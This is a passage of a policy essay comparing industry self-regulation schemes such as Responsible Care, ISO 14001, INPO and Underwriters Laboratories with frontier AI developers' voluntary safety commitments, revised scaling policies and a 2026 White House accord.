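Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether a given plant would be a member. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If political pressure in New Jersey persuades Dow to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons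 unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. The method works only if cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

Members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so membership cancelled out about four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain, but neither the paper nor its earlier draft found that the programme reduced pollution. The draft, which used a smaller sample, found no effect on average and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in some versions of the analysis.

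The same economists found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, which would still save $180 million a year.

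One explanation is that accidents cost companies more than routine pollution does. An explosion stops production and can kill a company's own workers, while toxic releases mostly harm people outside the company. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the losses from accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Companies therefore had good reasons of their own to use what they learned from each other about preventing accidents.

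### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association announced that members would need certificates from independent auditors, as many critics had recommended. By then the law had largely caught up with the original code, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Government rules covered 75 per cent of the code's activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. The certification system started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

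Auditors visited a company's headquarters and plants and certified its system for managing safety and pollution, but they didn't require any particular level of emissions.

In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on members' emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. These studies could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. But the results give little reason to expect outside audits to make a weak code effective.

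### ISO 14001 and compliance with the law

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, first published in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its effect on the environment, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities, and correct problems as they arise. Like ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for AI, the standard covers how a company manages and lets it choose its own targets, so a facility with a poor environmental record can still qualify.

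*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examines whether certified facilities obeyed the law more often. It covers 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution rules, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001, and counts the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules.

Facilities that seek a certificate may differ from the rest in ways that also affect compliance. Potoski and Prakash modelled which facilities would join from each one's size, earlier compliance, inspections, emissions and neighbourhood, and used that model to adjust the comparison between those that joined and those that didn't. They assumed that a facility's emissions affect its decision to join but have no separate effect on its compliance, because American air pollution rules mostly specify equipment and procedures rather than amounts emitted.

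By one estimate, certification reduced the time a facility spent breaking the rules by about 25 days a year. Most of this effect comes from adjusting for which facilities chose to join. Before that adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year. The estimate implies that certified facilities would have been out of compliance for nearly 70 days a year without certification, compared with about 46 for uncertified facilities. That is possible, since facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, but the result depends heavily on the model of who joined.

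Potoski and Prakash think annual outside audits stopped companies from ignoring the standard, and that better management prevented violations that came from ignorance of the rules. They found that facilities were more likely to join if government inspectors visited them more often, which suggests that companies wanted to impress regulators. All nine regulators they interviewed regarded the certificate as a sign of some commitment. Customers also mattered in some industries, and Ford required its suppliers to be certified. But only one of the three plant managers they interviewed described the certificate as a signal to consumers.

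Later research has produced mixed results. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 15 other studies that measured certified companies' pollution, emissions or energy use. By its account, seven found improvements, six found no significant effect and two had mixed results. Some of these studies are weak. One reported that 75 per cent of certified plants had reduced their emissions, but did not compare them with uncertified plants. Several that found no effect compared simple averages for around 100 companies or fewer. One of the largest, by King and colleagues in 2005, covered 7,899 facilities and found no significant link between certification and lower toxic releases.

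*Greener standards, cleaner production?* adds its own estimates for 512 multinational companies between 2013 and 2022. The estimates account for each company's performance in earlier years, because factories change slowly. Going from no certified facilities to all of them was associated with about 16 per cent less energy per unit of output and 13 per cent less greenhouse gas per unit of energy. Certified companies used more renewable energy, but their energy from other sources was no cleaner. These are associations, and the method relies on assumptions about how companies' past performance relates to unmeasured differences between them.

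A comparison of countries supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. The Estonian standards body EVS, in *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), reports preliminary Canadian research in which having 1 per cent more certificates was associated with 0.14 per cent lower emissions per unit of GDP. Countries with many certificates may also have stricter laws or newer factories, which could explain the lower emissions.

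Two differences may explain why audits helped with ISO 14001 but not with Responsible Care, whose certification followed the same model. First, the studies measured different things, and a good management system should do more to prevent missed paperwork and neglected equipment than to reduce emissions that the law allows. Second, facilities chose ISO 14001 because they wanted the certificate, whereas Responsible Care required audits of every member, including those that had joined for other reasons.

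A voluntary standard also has to balance strictness against the number of members. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, explain that a strict scheme attracts few members, but if everyone joins a scheme, membership doesn't show who the leaders are. They also warn that the organisation behind a scheme may weaken its standards once the scheme has a good reputation, because reputations change slowly.

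### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other, and every operator joined. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* calls the accident the industry's "first significant wake-up call".

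INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants. It keeps the teams' reports and ratings from the public but shows the ratings to other operators. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed session where chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. A poor rating can also cost an operator money, because the operators' jointly owned insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

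INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of an operator. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of pressure from other operators. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its managers made few changes. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a severe report, and the company's chief executive and president left in 1988.

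Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers INPO a surprising success. The title refers to the reason operators accepted so much interference, which was that another bad accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant. American law also requires operators to share the damages if an accident costs more than the owner's insurance covers.

### Why companies police each other

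The economist Jean Tirole explained in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) how members of a group come to share a reputation. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge each member partly by the group's past conduct. If the group has a bad name, a careful member gets little credit and has less reason to stay careful. A bad reputation can therefore persist after the members who caused it have left, and new members may suffer for it.

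Shared blame gives companies a much stronger reason to make each other careful than to be careful themselves. Suppose there are 50 companies, and an accident at any plant would cost each of them $1 billion. A precaution that costs $10 million a year cuts the annual chance of an accident at one plant by a tenth of a percentage point. That saves the plant's owner only $1 million a year on average, so it won't pay for the precaution. But the other 49 companies would save $49 million a year between them, so they would be willing to fund inspectors and support a penalty of more than $9 million a year for any company that didn't take the precaution.

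Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, makes the same point about chemicals, where one company's failure often harms the whole industry. After Bhopal, chemical companies had good reason to police each other, but their association never used its main penalty. It also had an easier way to protect its members since, as King and Lenox note, an association worried about its reputation can try to change public opinion without changing what companies do.

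Each company also has more to lose when the group is smaller. If five companies shared the same total loss of $50 billion, each would have $10 billion at stake, and the precaution would save its owner $10 million a year, which is what it costs. A handful of AI developers should therefore need less outside pressure than 50 nuclear operators, provided that they would share the blame.

### How much safer INPO made nuclear plants

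Every American nuclear operator joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so its members can't be compared with similar operators that stayed out. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as one reason why programmes in concentrated industries are generally hard to evaluate. American plants became much more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Rees's account is therefore better evidence of how INPO influenced operators than of how many accidents it prevented.

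INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO had been inspecting the plant for more than 20 years.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the NRC with restoring good safety practices at several plants, which suggests that pressure from other operators had not been enough there. It also says the NRC's own managers dismissed warnings from staff. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, complained that the NRC had not verified 389 important safety improvements that operators said they had made. Both groups are critics of the NRC, but their complaints suggest that a regulator that backs up a voluntary scheme may not check operators very closely.

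### Underwriters Laboratories and the power of the shop

Electric lighting spread quickly in the late nineteenth century, and faulty wiring started many fires. Insurers paid for much of the damage. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill opened an insurer-funded laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark now appears on many kinds of goods.

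UL writes safety standards, tests samples and lets manufacturers put its mark on products that pass. Its inspectors then make unannounced visits to factories to check that the products still match the samples. If they don't, the manufacturer can lose the right to use the mark.

A manufacturer doesn't generally need UL's approval to sell an appliance to a household, but many large retailers refuse to stock appliances without a recognised mark. Most American states and cities have adopted versions of the National Electrical Code, which requires many types of equipment to be listed by a testing organisation that the local inspector accepts. Federal workplace rules also require much of the electrical equipment that employers use to be approved by a recognised laboratory. UL now competes with other laboratories for this work.

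The mark can work without every retailer taking part. Suppose a manufacturer makes $5 profit on each heater, and a safer switch would reduce that to $4. Ignoring the cost of testing, the manufacturer earns more by fitting the switch if shops that account for more than a fifth of its sales refuse heaters without the mark. Customers don't need to know anything about switches, because the shops' buyers check on their behalf.

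This system can also respond quickly to a new product. In late 2015 battery-powered hoverboards began catching fire in people's homes, and Amazon asked sellers for proof that their boards met safety standards. UL began certifying the boards' electrical systems early in 2016. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission then warned manufacturers and retailers that it could seize or recall boards that didn't meet UL's requirements, so within a few months of the fires a private standard had much of the force of law.

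Manufacturers pay UL for testing, so UL has the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies and the auditors in Gujarat. But people discover a dangerous heater much sooner than a bad mortgage security. A manufacturer may sell a million heaters, and a fault that starts a fire in one in 10,000 of them would cause about 100 fires. Insurers, fire investigators and courts would then ask who approved the heater, and UL would find it hard to keep selling its mark if certified heaters often started fires.

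It is hard to say how many fires the mark has prevented, because building codes, wiring and materials all improved over the same period, and most products that could serve as a comparison group carry a similar mark. UL's history is good evidence that a private mark can become almost unavoidable, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the mark's effect comparable to those for Responsible Care.

### How AI development compares

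Andrew King later looked for what effective schemes have in common. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives his answer. Some outside force, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation, disciplines the members. Somebody impartial checks compliance, and members have a forum where they can change the rules. The four industries, and AI, can also be compared on five more specific points:

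| | Responsible Care | ISO 14001 | INPO | UL | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible failures** | Accidents, yes; pollution, mainly through official records | Violations that inspectors find | Accidents are rare, but inspections find weaknesses | Yes, usually soon after sale | Many faults in released models; much less inside companies |
| **Shared blame** | Strong after Bhopal | Weak | Very strong | Weak | Partial |
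| **Power to expel or fine** | Expulsion, unused when King and Lenox wrote | Loss of certificate | Higher premiums, or a report to the NRC | Loss of the mark | No penalties in the White House accord |
| **A paying customer for safety** | Few | Some industrial buyers | Few, though the insurer charges for risk | Retailers, builders and employers | Mostly for harm to the customer |
| **A public regulator in reserve** | For pollution above legal limits | Yes | Yes, with power to close plants | Yes | Still limited in the United States |

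The White House accord most resembles Responsible Care after 2005, since both combine internal management, outside audits and voluntary membership. Responsible Care's certification had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents, and the accord's members don't even face the threat of expulsion. The accord might still do better if its auditors test models and publish their findings, instead of only checking that a company has procedures.

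**Visible failures.** When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, some of its millions of users will notice, as they would with a faulty heater. An unsafe training run is harder to detect, like a chemical release before 1987, the first year for which King and Lenox had government figures. They could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law made plants report their emissions in detail, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Outsiders have no comparable figures on how carefully AI developers handle unreleased models.

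A catastrophic AI accident, like a nuclear meltdown, would be too rare for a clean record to be strong evidence of safety. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) dealt with this problem by inspecting plants often and taking small failings seriously. Auditors could do the same for AI if developers gave them enough access.

A disaster caused by one AI developer could hurt all of them if governments responded by restricting the whole industry. A smaller failure, though, may benefit a rival. Suppose a scandal at one developer costs a competitor $100 million through new rules but also brings it customers worth $300 million. The competitor comes out $200 million ahead, so it has no financial reason to help prevent the scandal.

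Nuclear operators seldom had this temptation. During INPO's early years, most of them were regulated utilities that supplied electricity in separate areas, so an accident at one plant didn't send its customers to another operator. They could also share what they knew about safety without helping a competitor. King and Lenox cite this lack of competition, the small number of companies and the NRC's presence as possible reasons INPO did better than Responsible Care.

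Certificates could even weaken shared blame. If outsiders can easily tell careful AI developers from careless ones, a careful developer has less to fear from a rival's accident and less reason to police that rival. INPO kept its ratings of nuclear plants secret, so the public continued to judge the plants as a group. Confidential ratings may therefore give developers more reason to improve each other's conduct, although public rankings give each a stronger reason to improve its own. Customers and recruits also couldn't use confidential ratings to choose between developers, so this approach needs strong penalties from within the industry or from a regulator.

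**Power to expel or fine.** Expulsion only hurts a company that needs to belong. An appliance maker that lost the UL mark could lose most of the shops that sell its products, and American brokers generally have to belong to their regulator, FINRA, to deal with the public. A chemical company could still sell chemicals after leaving its association, and an AI developer that left the accord could likewise go on selling its models. Antitrust law may also limit how far competitors can punish each other, a problem King and Lenox saw in the chemical industry.

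**Some customers have reason to pay for safety.** Businesses that deploy AI agents have a reason to demand certification, much as shops demand a UL mark, because they could be liable if an agent deletes files or leaks data. The AIUC-1 standard for agents, which is linked to insurance, follows UL's approach quite closely. Cloud companies that sell other developers' models could act like those shops and refuse models without a certificate. But some of them, including Google and Microsoft, also develop their own models, so they might be tempted to write rules that suit themselves.

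UL's customers were trying to avoid fires on their own premises. Where AI mostly endangers people other than the buyer, it looks more like the chemical industry, where members of Responsible Care appear to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

All four schemes operated alongside government rules, and the two that gained the most influence over companies, INPO and UL, could call on a public authority. The best result for ISO 14001 is also about compliance with existing law, and Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would still work if the law were weaker. A certificate for AI management can't improve compliance with safety rules that don't exist. As of early December 2026, the US Congress had not passed the bills that would let officials block a dangerous frontier model.

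## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

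### What the companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended largely on what it chose to publish.

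The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 per cent). The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60 per cent. Pressure from fellow members might explain this, but the six also include the companies that build the most powerful models, and those companies have more to report.

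The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent across three questions. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, earned no points.

These low scores don't prove that anyone broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company that guards its weights well may not want to publish its methods, because that could help thieves. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they required little of a company that never built one.

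A high score doesn't prove much either, since a company could earn a point for advancing AI safety research that it would have done without a pledge. Wang and colleagues want companies to report, six months after making a pledge, what they did about each part of it. Without such reports, customers and recruits can't tell a company that broke its promise from one that kept it quietly, so breaking a promise poses little risk to a company's reputation.

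### Early access and the Seoul deadline

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI safety institute test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute did later test some models before release, so the problem was at least partly delay rather than outright refusal.

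In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Zhipu from Asia. Four more companies had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't mitigate its risks.

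The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That March, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those missing from METR's list, and xAI had published only a draft.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't have caused those. But the other nine companies published theirs afterwards, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did so in the month of the deadline. This is better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than anything in the White House scores, probably because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date. The promise not to develop a dangerous model could require a much larger sacrifice, and each company decides for itself when a risk is too high.

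### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic originally made a promise that would be costly to keep. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's 2023 statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

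By then Anthropic had revised the policy several times, and it has continued to do so:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months instead of every three; general requirements replace some detailed rules for testing; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for its next safety level before building models at the current one |
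| May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Conditional promises replace the unconditional one; Anthropic adds public risk reports, published safety goals and some outside review |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it may still pause; its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gains power to approve outside reviewers |
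| July 2026 | A narrower threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, see the full risk reports |

Some of these changes strengthened the policy, but most of those before 2026 gave Anthropic more freedom. The May 2025 change looks especially convenient, since Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to that security standard. Anthropic said the relevant dangers didn't depend much on the few employees capable of stealing a model.

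In October 2024 Anthropic also admitted that it had broken some of its own rules. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The admission counts in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders might never have discovered the lapses. But Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the time allowed.

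The February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, changed much more. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore said of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

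An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December, contains the same three promises. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons development.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
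| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

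The last case matters most in a race and may be the most common. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals and is 90 per cent sure that each has contained the risk. If its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 66 per cent sure that all four have. So unless outsiders can inspect every leading developer, Anthropic will seldom have the strong evidence that would oblige it to match its rivals.

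### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved the right to do

OpenAI had already allowed itself to change its safety requirements in response to its rivals. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, let it release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it announced a new version, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

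OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. That last condition may not provide much protection, because if several developers adopted the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

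Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them itself unless other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause, because Google DeepMind could withhold the safeguards even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

### A threshold met and a model delayed

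Anthropic's revised policy was soon tested. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company disclosed, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet this threshold is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones.

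The narrower definition adopted in July had made the threshold harder to meet, because it no longer counted cases where AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, although a company trying to avoid its own rules could have used this definition to wait for more evidence.

An outside review partly supported Anthropic's earlier judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold at that point.

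Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its own plan, it should keep records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious conduct, start ambitious security projects and publish its findings. The recommendations for the industry are stricter and call for a strong argument that even thieves backed by powerful states couldn't use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

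On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

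The conditional promises probably didn't require this delay. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival was close. The delay also went further than some observers expected. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's first filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

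Still, a six-week delay is a modest sacrifice. In Gan's model of the race, falling six weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals cuts a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 31 per cent. The real loss may be smaller, because Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research that will make up some of the time, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors, while Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

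Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market next opened. One morning's trading is too little evidence that investors were rewarding safety, particularly as rumours of a breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend.

Anthropic has kept some of its less demanding promises. Amodei offered in September to admit embedded evaluators, and they had started work by November. In October the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But Anthropic itself set this goal and judged whether it had been met.

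### Eroding promises or honest ones

Sceptics can point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used these changes to give themselves more freedom as their models became more capable and competition increased. A promise that lapses when a rival is close and careless about safety gives no protection in the situation that makes people worry about a race.

Anthropic's defenders say that it never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite explains that the old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The same person accepts that the company gave people a different impression. One reader replied that the old policy clearly read as unconditional, which makes the change "massive". Recruits who joined Anthropic because of the old promise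 may agree.

There is also a case for openly revising a promise that a company no longer intends to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for giving up hard commitments but thinks it better to break them officially now than silently later. Rivals and governments can plan around a weak promise if they know it is weak.

Game theory only partly supports promising to be careful on the condition that rivals are too. In an assurance game, a developer loses out if it is careful and its rival isn't, so it has good reason not to promise care unconditionally. But if the rival believed an unconditional promise, it would do better by being careful too, whereas if each developer waited for proof of the other's care, both could remain careless. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would exploit an unconditional promise.

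The pledge that Han and colleagues modelled avoids this waiting because it takes effect for both developers at once, and each can then punish the other for cheating. The companies' separate frameworks don't take effect together. Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough, so a developer that never intended to slow down could publish the same appendix and never judge the evidence strong enough.

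Watching how developers respond when their rivals improve their safeguards would help to distinguish the two explanations. A developer that made a conditional promise sincerely should strengthen its safeguards when rivals do, as well as weaken them when rivals do. Anthropic's appendix commits it to matching careful rivals, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 clause only allows it to relax its safeguards. If Anthropic delayed a model because its rivals had better safeguards, that would be strong evidence that its promise was sincere. If developers kept loosening their rules shortly before releasing models that would have broken them, that would suggest erosion.

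A sincere developer should also help its rivals check its conduct, since it wants them to trust it enough to take care themselves. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It gave METR extensive access to private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but an insincere company could give the same reason. An evaluator trusted by all the leading developers could tell each of them whether the others had met their conditions without revealing the underlying data.

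The delayed model will be another test. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. That decision would be easier to judge if Anthropic said beforehand what progress it required and let an outside evaluator check whether it had made that progress.

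## Whether a scheme can include the rivals that matter, and do so lawfully

Anthropic promises to match its rivals' protection only if every close rival has contained the danger, so one careless rival would release it from that promise. Developers that stay out can also weaken other voluntary schemes, though how much depends on what the scheme is meant to prevent.

### What one outsider can undo

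An outsider does the most damage when a scheme asks its members to give up speed. Suppose three developers run the race game at p = 0.6, and two of them have agreed to take care. If the third skips precautions, it wins and the members get none of the prize. If one member quits and becomes careless too, it ties with the outsider and can expect about 30 a round. The other member then does better by quitting as well, because it can expect 20 instead of nothing. Since the outsider moves 1.5 steps for every step a careful member takes, it could start a 100-step race 40 steps behind and still win.

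Partial coverage does much more good against accidents that each developer might cause independently. If five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 per cent. A scheme that cut the risk to 0.5 per cent at four of them would lower the total to 3.9 per cent, about four fifths of the reduction it would achieve by including all five.

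Misuse is harder to prevent this way. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the least guarded model that is good enough, so safeguards on four models achieve little if a fifth is just as capable and has none.

### The White House accord

The White House accord includes most of the leading American developers. It is a single page, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of controls at length. Each company should have:

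1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems
3. an independent auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the reports.

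President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the White House lunch where the others agreed to it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). This matters because both companies run cloud businesses that could have refused to sell uncertified models. Two weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out the company's own proposals (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*).

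The accord may have attracted so many rivals partly because it requires so little of them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Both had publicly opposed a stronger plan, a regulator run jointly by government and industry, for which the White House had prepared a draft order. Their opposition stalled that plan, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information.

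Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding national security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the wording makes it impossible to show that anyone has broken a promise. The companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only about meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices. Nothing in the text limits how fast they may go, and Martin argues that their commercial incentives to keep testing potentially dangerous models remain the same.

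The companies became more specific on 3 December, when they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of December, each company is to have its own safety monitoring team, an outside auditor under contract, and a published plan, with dates, for its technical controls. By the end of January, each is to set its own minimum standards for those controls and aims to convene a committee of independent directors to check its compliance.

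This is an improvement. The Seoul commitments suggest that companies are more likely to act when they have promised something specific by a set date, and anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the company does not have to publish what the auditor finds. The company also has only four weeks to choose an auditor, and nobody has settled who is qualified to audit a frontier developer.

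### SAFA and the regulator it copies

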